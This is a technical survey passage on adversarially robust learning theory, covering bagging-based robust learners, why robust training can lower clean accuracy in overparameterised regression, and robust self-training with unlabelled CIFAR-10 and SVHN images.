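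Hanneke and Shaeiri also match the ordinary rate in the agnostic case, where Montasser's bound is larger by a logarithmic factor. If R* is the lowest robust error in the class, their learner exceeds it by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^{*}\,(V+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

When R* is tiny, the first term nearly disappears and the realizable rate returns.

Both learners use bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. They train the same method on many random subsamples and take a majority vote. An attacker can fool a single classifier by finding one weak point near the input, and every classifier may have such points near many inputs. Fooling the vote requires one perturbed input that misleads at least half of the classifiers. Montasser proves that for most test examples even the worst perturbation misleads only a small share of the classifiers trained on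 different samples, although each classifier may have a high robust error alone.

### Binomial bagging and the counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability ½. In its exact form, the learner applies robust empirical risk minimisation to all 2ⁿ subsets of the n training examples and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

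In their proof for the realizable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out one example at a time, run the whole procedure on the rest, and check whether the vote correctly classifies every permitted perturbation of the missing example. They prove that it fails to do so for at most 60V examples, however large n is.

For each of these q examples, we choose one perturbed version that the vote gets wrong and call it the example's witness. At least half of the classifiers trained without the example are wrong on its witness. Half of all subsets omit the example, so at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ classifiers are wrong on that witness. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong on at least q/4 witnesses. No classifier can be wrong on more than q, so at least one in sixteen subsets produces a classifier that is wrong on at least q/5 witnesses.

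By Sauer's lemma, these classifiers produce at most (eq/V)^V different patterns of errors on the witnesses, so at least one pattern with q/5 or more errors comes from at least 2ⁿ/(16(eq/V)^V) different subsets.

But a classifier trained on an example is right on every permitted perturbation of it, including its witness. Any subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit all the examples whose witnesses are wrong. There are at least q/5 of them, which leaves at most 2^(n−q/5) possible subsets. Combining the two counts gives

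$$2^{q/5}\ \le\ 16\left(\frac{eq}{V}\right)^{V}.$$

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side polynomially. At q = 60V, the left side is 4,096^V and the right side is about 16 × 163^V, so the inequality already fails. For V = 1, using the exact count in Sauer's lemma lowers the limit from 60 to 48.

An omitted example is equivalent to a new test example for the vote trained on the other n − 1 examples, so the expected robust error of binomial bagging is at most 60V/n. Hanneke and Shaeiri turn this bound on the expected error into a guarantee with probability 1 − δ by running the procedure on the first t examples for every t from about n/4 to n − 1 and taking a majority of the resulting votes. If that majority is wrong on an example, at least half of the votes are wrong on it, so the final robust error is at most twice the average robust error of the votes.

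This argument requires robust training. Without it, a classifier that fits an example may still misclassify its witness, so the limit on the number of subsets would not hold.

The bound 60V/n is far too loose for image networks. Even for halfspaces through the origin at CIFAR-10's dimension, it falls below 100% only with more than 184,000 examples, and the training set has 50,000. For a network with a VC dimension of 36 million, roughly the number of parameters in WRN-28-10, getting below 100% would require more than two billion examples.

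### The cost in training runs

Both papers measure computation by the number of calls to a training oracle, which performs robust empirical risk minimisation exactly. The 2019 learner needs on the order of n^V calls. Exact binomial bagging needs 2ⁿ calls, which is feasible only for the smallest training sets, so Hanneke and Shaeiri also analyse a version that uses random subsets. This version needs on the order of V* + log(n/δ) calls for each of the roughly 3n/4 values of t.

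Montasser's learner needs far fewer calls, of order V* + log(1/δ) in total. For each call it picks a random t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t, and trains on them. The dual VC dimension appears in this count because the sampled vote must be close to the full vote on every possible input at once. The calls can run in parallel in both methods, while the boosting in the 2019 learner has to run in sequence.

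Montasser also proves that for every V there are classes with V* = 2^(V+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than V* calls can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, regardless of how many examples it has. With so few calls, there are always two inputs with opposite true labels on which all the returned classifiers agree, and the learner has almost no information about which input has which label. In ordinary PAC learning, a vote of three classifiers is enough to reach the optimal rate. Robustness can therefore require exponentially more training runs even though it does not require more data.

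### Why the √d gap remains

These results and the Gaussian theorem are both correct, although they seem to conflict. A PAC guarantee must hold even for the hardest distribution for a class, while the Gaussian theorem covers one particular problem. The table compares the two for linear classifiers, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Problem in d dimensions | Examples for low standard error | Examples for low robust error |
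|---|---|---|
| Gaussian classes of Schmidt and colleagues, fixed budget | 1 | √d |
| Separated classes of Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 1/α | d/α |
| Hardest distribution | d/α | d/α |

Halfspaces through the origin have VC dimension d, so the general guarantee requires on the order of d examples with or without an attacker. The Gaussian problem requires fewer in both cases, especially for standard learning. At d = 10,000, standard learning needs on the order of 1 example and robust learning 100, compared with 10,000 for the general guarantee. The Gaussian clouds overlap, so the problem is not exactly realizable. But the best robust error in the earlier worked example is below 10⁻³⁵, which makes the agnostic bound practically the same as the realizable one.

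In the worst case over distributions, any extra examples that robust learning needs are due to the learning rule, not to missing information. Where robust empirical risk minimisation fails, as in the class with private weak points, a vote among several classifiers can learn robustly from the same examples. In the Gaussian problem, the √d gap is due to missing information. Robust empirical risk minimisation is already a good rule for halfspaces, and voting cannot remove the gap because the lower bound applies to every algorithm.

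The guarantee also covers clean accuracy, because standard error is never higher than robust error. In the realizable case, bagging robust classifiers therefore achieves a standard error of at most α with the same order of examples that ordinary learning needs in the worst case. On an easier distribution, ordinary learning may do much better than its worst case, so robust learning may still lose clean accuracy at a given n. In the agnostic case, the guarantee is only relative to the lowest robust error, and the classifier that achieves it may have a high standard error however many examples there are.

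All of this assumes that a perturbed input keeps its original label. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* also reviews results for a definition that compares each prediction with the true label of the perturbed input. Diochnos and colleagues showed that, under this definition, the number of examples needed for many classes grows exponentially with the input dimension, even when the attacker's budget is small relative to that dimension.

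### Bagging adversarially trained networks

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues recommended bagging and other ensembles as a direction for robust learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri's paper is purely theoretical and leaves open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve robust generalisation or reduce robust overfitting, the rise in robust test error late in training.

Adversarial training only approximates the oracle in the theorems. It can produce a network that correctly classifies every CIFAR-10 training image under the attack used in training, but the proof requires each classifier to withstand every permitted perturbation of its training examples. Voting also helps only if networks trained on different subsets have different weak points. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so the networks probably share many weak points. An experiment testing the ensemble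 would have to attack the vote directly, since an attack designed for one member could overstate the ensemble's robustness.

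## Linear regression with more parameters than examples

The PAC guarantees do not explain why adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues offered an explanation that combines limited data with overparameterisation. They showed that correctly labelled perturbations can raise the minimum-norm interpolator's error on unaltered inputs. This can happen even though the regression has no noise and the true function has zero standard error and zero robust error, which would seem to rule out any conflict between accuracy and robustness.

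### One training example and three parameters

Each target is y = x·θ*, where θ* is the true parameter vector, and there are more parameters than examples. Raghunathan and colleagues compare two minimum-norm interpolators. The standard fit interpolates the original examples, while the augmented fit also interpolates the perturbed points. The standard error is the mean squared error on new, unaltered inputs,

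$$L(\theta)=(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the input distribution, which is the covariance matrix if the inputs average zero. A wrong parameter therefore costs more when its input coordinate varies more.

Suppose θ* = (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is x = (0, 0, 1), with target 1. This example fixes the third parameter at 1 but doesn't constrain the other two, so the minimum-norm rule sets them to zero. Now add the point (1, 1, 0), which is a consistent perturbation of the training example because its true target is also 1. The first two parameters must now sum to 1, so the minimum-norm rule sets each to 0.5.

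The augmented fit is closer to the true parameters than the standard fit, at a distance of 0.71 instead of 1, and it predicts the perturbed point correctly, where the standard fit predicts 0. It can still have a larger standard error. Suppose the first two input coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 9. The standard fit is wrong only in the first parameter, so its standard error is 1² × 1 = 1. The augmented fit is wrong by 0.5 in both, so its standard error is 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 2.5. The extra point halved the error in the first parameter but introduced an error in the second, where the input variance is nine times as large.

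In general, let the two unseen parameters be θ₁ and θ₂, with variances λ₁ and λ₂, and let the third parameter be θ₁ + θ₂ so that the extra point stays consistent. The augmented fit assigns (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 to both unseen parameters. Its standard error is (λ₁ + λ₂)(θ₁ − θ₂)²/4, compared with λ₁θ₁² + λ₂θ₂² for the standard fit. If θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, the augmented fit is worse exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

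For the parameters (1, 0), this means that the second variance must be more than three times the first.

| True θ₁, θ₂ | Variances λ₁, λ₂ | Standard error without the extra point | Standard error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1, 0.5 | 1, 9 | 3.25 | 0.625 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 9 | 9 | 2.5 |

The same extra point helps in the last two rows because the true function depends more on the second coordinate, where the standard fit's estimate of zero causes a large error.

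More labelled data removes the harm that the extra point can do to standard error when there is only one training example. With a second example in general position, the two examples and the extra point determine all three parameters, so the augmented fit is exact, while the standard fit usually still has some error. With three or more such examples, both fits are exact and the extra point makes no difference.

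A better choice of norm also prevents the increase in standard error. The Euclidean norm penalises the two unseen parameters equally, although a mistake of the same size in the second adds nine times as much to the standard error. If the learner minimised θ₁² + 9θ₂² instead, fitting the extra point would give θ₁ = 0.9 and θ₂ = 0.1, and the standard error would fall from 1 to 0.1. This requires knowing Σ, which a learner can estimate from unlabelled inputs, as robust self-training does implicitly.

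### The formula for any number of dimensions

The standard fit is correct in every direction that the training inputs span and zero in all the others. Its error is therefore the part of θ* in the unseen directions. The extra points reveal some of these directions. Let v be the part of θ* that they reveal and w the part that remains hidden, which is at right angles to v. Augmentation then changes the parameter error from v + w to w. Theorem 1 of Raghunathan and colleagues follows by expanding the squares:

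$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})-L(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})=v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

A positive value means that augmentation helps. The first term is the benefit of learning v and is never negative. The second term is negative when the errors v and w partly cancel in the standard fit's predictions, because correcting v removes that cancellation. In the example, v = (0.5, 0.5) and w = (0.5, −0.5), which cancel exactly in the second coordinate. The two terms are 2.5 and −4, so the standard error rises by 1.5.

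Augmentation cannot raise the standard error under any of these conditions:

- Σ is the identity matrix or a multiple of it. Since v and w are at right angles, the second term is then zero.
- The training inputs and extra points together span the whole space. Nothing remains hidden, so w = 0 and the augmented fit is exact.
- There is one extra point, and its component in the unseen directions is an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that Σ stretches without rotating. Σv is then a multiple of v, which again makes the second term zero.

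The paper's main text applies the last condition to the extra point itself, but for the proof to work, the condition must hold for the point's component in the unseen directions. If that component mixes eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, the extra point does harm for at least one true function.

How unequal the variances must be before an extra point raises the standard error depends on the point. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that no single point can raise it if the largest eigenvalue of Σ is at most twice the smallest and the unseen part of θ* is an eigenvector. In the example, with true values (1, 0), a factor of two is the exact threshold. Above it, some extra point raises the error, although the point (1, 1) does so only above a factor of three. At a factor of nine, the worst direction raises the error to 2.53, so (1, 1) is nearly the worst choice. For pixel values in natural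 images, the factor is far above two because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

A large increase in standard error also requires a complicated true function. Raghunathan and colleagues show that, for given data, extra points and Σ, the squared length of θ* must exceed that of the standard fit by at least an amount proportional to the increase in error. The harm therefore arises when a simple function predicts well on most inputs but the true function has additional detail.

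Raghunathan and colleagues show the same effect without the Euclidean norm, using the rule that minimises the sum of absolute parameter values, which prefers fits with few non-zero parameters. In their example, fitting a consistent perturbation moves all the weight from one parameter to another. The new fit is right on a rare type of input but wrong on a more common one that the standard fit predicted correctly. When they repeat this construction across many coordinates, the ratio of the two fits' standard errors grows at least in proportion to the dimension.

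### A staircase and a straight line

Theorem 1 also applies to curve fitting, because a curve built from fixed basis functions is linear in its coefficients. Raghunathan and colleagues use cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces. Among the splines that fit the data, they choose the one with the least total curvature, measured by the integral of the squared second derivative. The true function is a staircase that rounds each input t down to a whole number. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, where the staircase coincides with the straight line f(t) = t. The remaining inputs are slightly to the right of a whole number, on the same stair, and are the consistent perturbations.

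If the training set contains only whole numbers, the standard fit is the straight line, which is correct at every whole number, including those missing from the training set, and slightly wrong at the perturbed inputs. The augmented spline has to level off at each training example and climb in between, which also changes its predictions beyond the data. Suppose there are ten stairs, numbered 0 to 9, and the training examples cover the first five. The augmented spline must be flat across part of stair 4 and stays flat from there on, so it predicts 4 at the top of the staircase, where the true value is 9.

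This is a conflict between local and global fit. The eigenvectors of Σ here are waves along the input axis. Slow waves have large eigenvalues, because an error in the overall trend affects many inputs, and fast waves have small ones. A perturbed point next to a training example has both fast and slow components. Fitting it captures local detail but also disturbs the trend, which corresponds to the second coordinate of the three-dimensional example. Raghunathan and colleagues placed training examples at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and tested the effect of adding single extra points. Perturbed points near the upper end of this range, where they tilt the extrapolation, did the most harm.

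Augmentation can increase the error by an arbitrarily large factor. In one family of staircases, the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of stairs s, and the upper half is rare enough to be absent from the training set with constant probability. The standard fit's error falls to zero, while the ratio of augmented to standard error grows at least as fast as s². Part of this growth comes from the staircase becoming taller, which increases the error of a flat extrapolation.

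Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) constructed a convex problem that produces a similar staircase under conditions closer to adversarial training. The targets contained noise, the robust fit minimised the worst loss over each training point and its two neighbours, and both the standard and robust methods used the amount of smoothing that gave the lowest test error. With 40 examples, the robust fit was a staircase that generalised badly. As the training set grew, the gap between the robust and standard fits closed and then reversed, because the robust fit was already correct at rare perturbed inputs where the standard fit was still wrong. Because the problem is convex, a poor local minimum cannot explain the result. The effect also does not depend on an exact fit, since neither method had to interpolate the noisy data.

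When the true function was a flat line instead of a staircase, adversarial training reduced error on clean inputs at all sample sizes by averaging out noise. It had a similar benefit on MNIST, which was largest for small training sets. Adversarial training should therefore reduce clean accuracy only when the robust function is much more complicated than one that predicts well on typical inputs.

### The gap on CIFAR-10 as the training set grows

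The main evidence from neural networks is that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training narrows as the CIFAR-10 training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues measured this with WRN-40-2, a smaller network from the same family as the baseline. In the 2020 experiments on the full training set, standard training reached 94.63% clean accuracy. Adversarial training reached 94.15% at 1/255 and 92.69% at 2/255, which is about 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points lower.

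The gap does not have to disappear just because it shrinks. Both error rates fall as the training set grows, so their difference could shrink even if adversarial training always multiplied the error by the same factor. On the full training set, that factor is 1.09 at 1/255 and 1.36 at 2/255. If it stayed constant, the gap would approach zero only as fast as the error from standard training did.

Raghunathan and colleagues explain that their small network could fit perturbed training images only at low perturbation budgets. Extending the result to 8/255 assumes that the perturbations are still consistent and the network is still expressive enough at that budget. The 2020 experiments also weighted clean and perturbed images equally, which probably protects clean accuracy better than training on perturbed images alone.

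In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for Gaussian and binary data under ℓ∞ attacks that more examples can widen the clean-error gap, and worked out when further data begins to narrow it. They found the same behaviour in linear regression experiments. A trend over one range of sample sizes may therefore reverse in another. Tsipras and colleagues observed a reversal in the opposite direction, with an early benefit followed by a later loss.

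Later models have reduced the loss of clean accuracy without eliminating it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust models with standard ones. For the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, clean accuracy averages 7.6 points below that of a standard network with the same or a similar architecture. The ten most robust average 93.7% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best standard model. The average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024. Only about a quarter of the 98 models used additional data, and they differ in size and training method, so these figures do not extend Raghunathan and colleagues' curve.

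Even a curve that reached zero would support the limited-data explanation more than the specific mechanism in Theorem 1. Raghunathan and colleagues did not vary the number of parameters in this experiment, and they did not measure which norm their networks effectively minimise or how that norm relates to the covariance of the features.

### Fixed extra points and worst-case attacks

The linear analysis adds a fixed set of perturbed points, whereas adversarial training chooses new ones for the current model. The linear analysis also allows only consistent perturbations, which must be orthogonal to θ* because any other change alters the true target. An attacker who can move the input anywhere within an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball can always choose a perturbation that is not orthogonal to θ*.

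Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, analysed such attacks in noiseless linear regression with more parameters than examples. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, the worst-case training loss has the exact form

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i-x_i\cdot\theta|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1\big)^2.$$

The attack therefore acts as a penalty on large parameters. Deng and colleagues show that an ℓ∞ attack is equivalent to the LASSO, a standard method that favours fits with few non-zero parameters, and that an ℓ2 attack leads to ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of θ. If the true function uses few coordinates and the inputs satisfy a regularity condition, the distance between the ℓ∞ solution and θ* is at most proportional to ε.

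In the three-dimensional case, adversarial training on the single example against an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack with any budget below 1 gives (0, 0, 1), the same as the standard fit, so the standard error stays at 1. The harm in Theorem 1 comes from the direction of the extra point, which links an unseen low-variance coordinate to an unseen high-variance one. A bounded attack that treats all directions alike does not create this link.

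Real worst-case training can still cause a similar loss in classification, where a perturbation may change the input without changing its label. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) studied two classes that differ only in their first coordinate, which is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The remaining coordinates are Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so the true label never changes and the best classifier has zero standard and robust error. Training selects the linear classifier with the largest margin on the attacked examples.

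With fewer examples than dimensions, the noise coordinates alone can separate the training examples by chance. The attack makes the first coordinate less useful for separating them, so the classifier relies more on the noise. For r = 12, noise of unit variance, 10,000 dimensions and 50 examples, the error formula of Clarysse and colleagues gives a standard error of about 0.5% for standard training and about 26% for adversarial training with a budget of 4.5. With 500 examples, the errors are practically zero and about 2%. This supports the idea that few examples and many dimensions can together reduce clean accuracy, even without fixed extra points.

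Their result concerns directed attacks, which target the information that identifies the class. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training against black 2 × 2 masks gave a higher robust error than standard training, but on larger subsets it helped. These masks are visible and cover part of the object, unlike the small ℓ∞ changes used in most measurements of the tradeoff.

### Noise, other augmentations and trained networks

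Theorem 1 assumes no noise, so it also misses a benefit of augmentation. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, studied models that train only their last layer on fixed features, with noisy targets and random augmentations. Averaging over the augmentations adds a penalty on the feature directions they vary, which can greatly reduce the variance of the fit (its sensitivity to the particular training set). The penalty did not always increase the bias (the systematic part of the error), even when the features could not represent the true function. Augmentation can therefore harm linear models, but it does not generally do so. Random augmentations are milder than worst-case ones, however, so this does not show that adversarial training would be harmless in the same models.

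*The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) is a broader treatment of linear models with more parameters than examples. It describes augmentation as regularisation that acts on the eigenvalues of the data covariance. In its experiments, random rotation often gave a lower error than ridge regression or plain interpolation.

Image networks also show that the type of perturbation matters. Raghunathan and colleagues trained WRN-40-2 on CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about a tenth of the image size. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%. This is consistent with Theorem 1, under which some extra points are safe, but the theorem offers no practical way to predict which perturbations are safe for a network.

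Later work confirms that the training procedure's preference among possible fits matters under attack, although mostly for robust error. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) showed that the best type of regularisation for linear classifiers depends on the permitted perturbations. The optimisation algorithm and the architecture can each introduce an unsuitable preference, and experiments suggested that this preference also matters in deep networks. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) derived exact results for linear classifiers when the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in proportion. It identified which directions in the data carry the strongest tradeoff, and found that the tradeoff depends on how the geometry of the attack relates to that of the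 data.

*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) proposes a different mechanism for networks. In its model, an image can contain two features that each identify the class. Learning the second feature always reduces the clean training error, but once a network has learned the first, learning the second may not reduce the adversarial training error. The network then fails on clean images that contain only the second feature. Clean accuracy would fall because the network never learned that feature, rather than because training selected a poor function among those that fit the data. More examples would presumably help only if enough of them lacked the first feature.

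## Adding unlabelled images

If a shortage of examples causes the loss of clean accuracy, adding examples should reduce that loss. The experiments on fractions of CIFAR-10 could only remove images, because the dataset has no further labelled training images. In May and June 2019, four groups proposed adding unlabelled images, which are much cheaper to collect, mainly to raise robust accuracy. In 2020 Raghunathan and colleagues examined whether the same images also restore clean accuracy, which was the first direct test of the limited-data explanation.

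The method is robust self-training, which Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, describe as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
2. Let this network label the unlabelled images. Its answers are the pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network robustly on both sets of images, treating the pseudo-labels as true.

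The first network only has to label unaltered images correctly, and standard training is better at that than adversarial training.

### Why robustness depends less on labels

A classifier can fail under attack because it was already wrong about the unaltered input, or because its prediction changes somewhere within the perturbation budget. This gives the bound

$$\text{robust error}\ \le\ \text{standard error}+\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\ \text{for some permitted }\delta\big].$$

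The last term contains no labels, so a learner can estimate and reduce it with unlabelled inputs. It also accounts for most of the baseline adversarially trained network's robust error on CIFAR-10, which is 54.2%. The network misclassifies 12.7% of the test images without any attack, and another 41.5% only when they are perturbed.

A network could keep its predictions constant near each input by giving every image the same label. The pseudo-labels prevent this, and they don't have to be very accurate. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, varied the error rate of the labelling network from 7% to 48% by training it on fewer and fewer images. Robust accuracy barely changed up to an error rate of 23%. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points higher than the best result without unlabelled images.

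Clean accuracy was far more sensitive to label error. When Uesato and colleagues used pseudo-labels for standard training, clean accuracy fell by almost 0.8 points for every additional point of error. Pseudo-labels are therefore a better substitute for true labels when the goal is robust accuracy than when it is clean accuracy, which complicates using them to test the tradeoff.

### Unlabelled examples in the Gaussian model

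In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, standard learning needs one example, while robust learning needs on the order of √d. Uesato and colleagues prove that, in this model, one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough to give a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability. Carmon and colleagues prove a similar result for noisier data, where even standard learning needs more than one label.

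Both proofs use self-training with the averaging classifier. In the earlier case with 10,000 coordinates, a single labelled example gives a robust error above 99.9% but a standard error of about 10⁻⁹, so the classifier labels unaltered inputs almost perfectly. If it labels 16 new inputs and the learner averages those, the robust error drops to about 10⁻¹³, as it would with 16 true labels.

The method also works when the first classifier is poor. If a fraction q of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the average contains the true mean multiplied by 1 − 2q, plus noise that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With a third of the labels wrong, the signal falls to a third of its size, and the learner needs roughly nine times as many inputs to compensate. Whether a pseudo-label is wrong depends on the noise in its input, but only on the noise along the first classifier's weight vector, one direction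 out of d. To allow for such errors, the guarantee of Carmon and colleagues requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as their guarantee for labelled ones.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for the Gaussian model by using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. In this model, that direction is the line through the two class means, so labels are needed only to determine which end is the positive class. *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (2019) takes a more general approach, replacing each pseudo-label with weights over the possible labels, chosen according to the loss under attack.

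In the Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues mixed the unlabelled data with irrelevant inputs, which are pure noise and belong to neither class. If half of the inputs are noise, self-training needs four times as many in total, and thus twice as many relevant ones, as it would without noise.

These theorems show that unlabelled data closes the gap in sample complexity for robust error. They don't address a loss of clean accuracy, because in this setting a better estimate of the mean reduces both clean and robust error.

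### Robust self-training in linear regression

Raghunathan and colleagues address clean accuracy in their Theorem 2. The setting is again noiseless linear regression with more parameters than examples, where fitting consistent perturbations can raise the minimum-norm interpolator's standard error. Robust self-training starts from the standard fit and solves

$$\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ (\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})$$

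under two constraints. The solution must fit the labelled examples exactly, and it must give the same prediction for every permitted version of every input. The quantity it minimises is the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the standard fit on unlabelled inputs, so the standard fit's predictions act as the pseudo-labels.

Under the theorem, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the standard fit, and its robust error equals its standard error.

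The second part holds because the constraints keep both the prediction and the true target the same throughout the permitted set, so an attack cannot increase the loss.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove the first part by algebra, but it also has a short geometric proof. The parameter vectors that satisfy the constraints form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, and the true vector θ* belongs to it because the perturbations are consistent. Robust self-training picks the point of this set closest to the standard fit, with Σ defining distance. It is therefore a perpendicular projection, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

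$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})=L(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})+(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}).$$

The last term is never negative, so the standard error cannot rise. It falls by exactly the mean squared change in the predictions.

In the three-parameter example with variances 1 and 9, robust self-training gives the same fit as the variance-weighted norm, which lowers the standard error from 1 to 0.1. The mean squared change in the predictions is 0.9, which accounts for the whole improvement.

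The proof needs the learner to know Σ exactly, as it would with infinitely many unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. The minimum-norm augmented fit is also a projection of the standard fit onto the set of parameters that fit the required points, but it uses the identity matrix instead of Σ. In the three-parameter example, this change alone raises the standard error to 2.5. A sufficiently poor estimate of Σ, for example from unrepresentative inputs, could therefore make augmentation increase the standard error again.

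The staircase problem shows the same effect. Robust self-training stays close to the straight line at unlabelled inputs and keeps each stair flat, so it follows the staircase beyond the labelled examples. In the 2019 version of this problem, Raghunathan and colleagues found that robust self-training had a lower robust error than either standard or robust training.

### The 500,000-image experiment

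For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web-scraped collection of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same images to compare clean and robust accuracy under ordinary adversarial training and under TRADES. TRADES, a robust training method by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, combines the usual loss on unaltered images with a penalty for predictions that change within the budget. All the networks below are WRN-28-10, and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255.

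| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Consistency training | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |

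The extra images improved both accuracies for both methods. With adversarial training, clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7.

With the extra images, adversarial training reaches 91.8% clean accuracy and standard self-training reaches 96.4%. This gap of 4.6 points is down from 7.9 without the extra images. Comparing the 91.8% with the 95.2% of standard training gives a gap of only 3.4 points, but that standard model did not use the extra images. TRADES now trails standard training by 6.7 points, down from 11.2. Eleven times as many training images thus removed about two fifths of the loss in each case. The ratio of the errors changed less. Adversarial training multiplied the error on clean images by 2.6 without the extra images and by 2.3 with them.

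This partly supports the limited-data explanation. The loss shrank when data was added, as that explanation predicts, but the experiment cannot show whether the remaining 4.6 points would disappear with more images or reflect a conflict between robustness and accuracy in the distribution.

Theorem 2 does not carry over to these networks at this budget, because robust self-training fell short of the standard network's 95.2%. At smaller budgets, with the smaller WRN-40-2, robust self-training was more accurate than standard training. Its clean accuracy was 95.6% at 1/255 and 95.2% at 2/255, compared with 94.6% for standard training. Raghunathan and colleagues give no result for standard self-training with this network. If standard self-training added 0.4 points, as it did for WRN-28-10 when Carmon and colleagues held the training settings fixed, there would still be no tradeoff at either budget.

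Consistency training tests the role of the pseudo-labels by using the same 500,000 images without them and penalising only predictions that change under attack. Its robust accuracy was slightly higher than that of TRADES, and its clean accuracy was slightly lower. This fits the linear theory, in which staying close to the standard fit protects clean accuracy. Carmon and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that a robustly trained network never becomes accurate enough for its own predictions to guide its training.

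### Differences in training and attack

The rows of the table differ in training setup as well as data. The figures for adversarial training match those of a network published by Mądry and colleagues. Robust self-training, by contrast, computed half its loss on unaltered images, which probably favours clean accuracy and may account for some of the 4.5-point gain. Different settings also explain most of the apparent gain from standard self-training. With the settings of Carmon and colleagues, standard training reached 96.0% without any extra images.

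The comparison with TRADES is stronger evidence, because Carmon and colleagues retrained TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone with the same architecture and kept the most robust checkpoint. This network had 84.5% clean accuracy and 54.1% robust accuracy. Robust self-training reached 89.7% clean accuracy and, against the same attack, 62.5% robust accuracy, so the extra images improved them by 5.2 and 8.4 points.

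Weak attacks do not explain the gain in robustness either. Carmon and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer. This method gives a mathematical guarantee against every attack up to a given size. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the extra images raised guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

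### House numbers with true labels and pseudo-labels

SVHN allows a cleaner test. It has a core training set of about 73,000 images and an additional 531,000 labelled ones, so researchers can hide the additional labels and measure what difference they make. Carmon and colleagues did this with a WRN-16-8 network, the TRADES loss and a budget of 4/255. They also report standard training on the same data, which makes it possible to calculate the loss of clean accuracy in each case:

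| Training images | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust training | Loss in points | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 96.6% | 94.7% | 1.9 | 75.3% |
| plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 97.1% | 0.0 | 86.0% |
| plus 531,000 with true labels | 98.2% | 97.5% | 0.7 | 86.4% |

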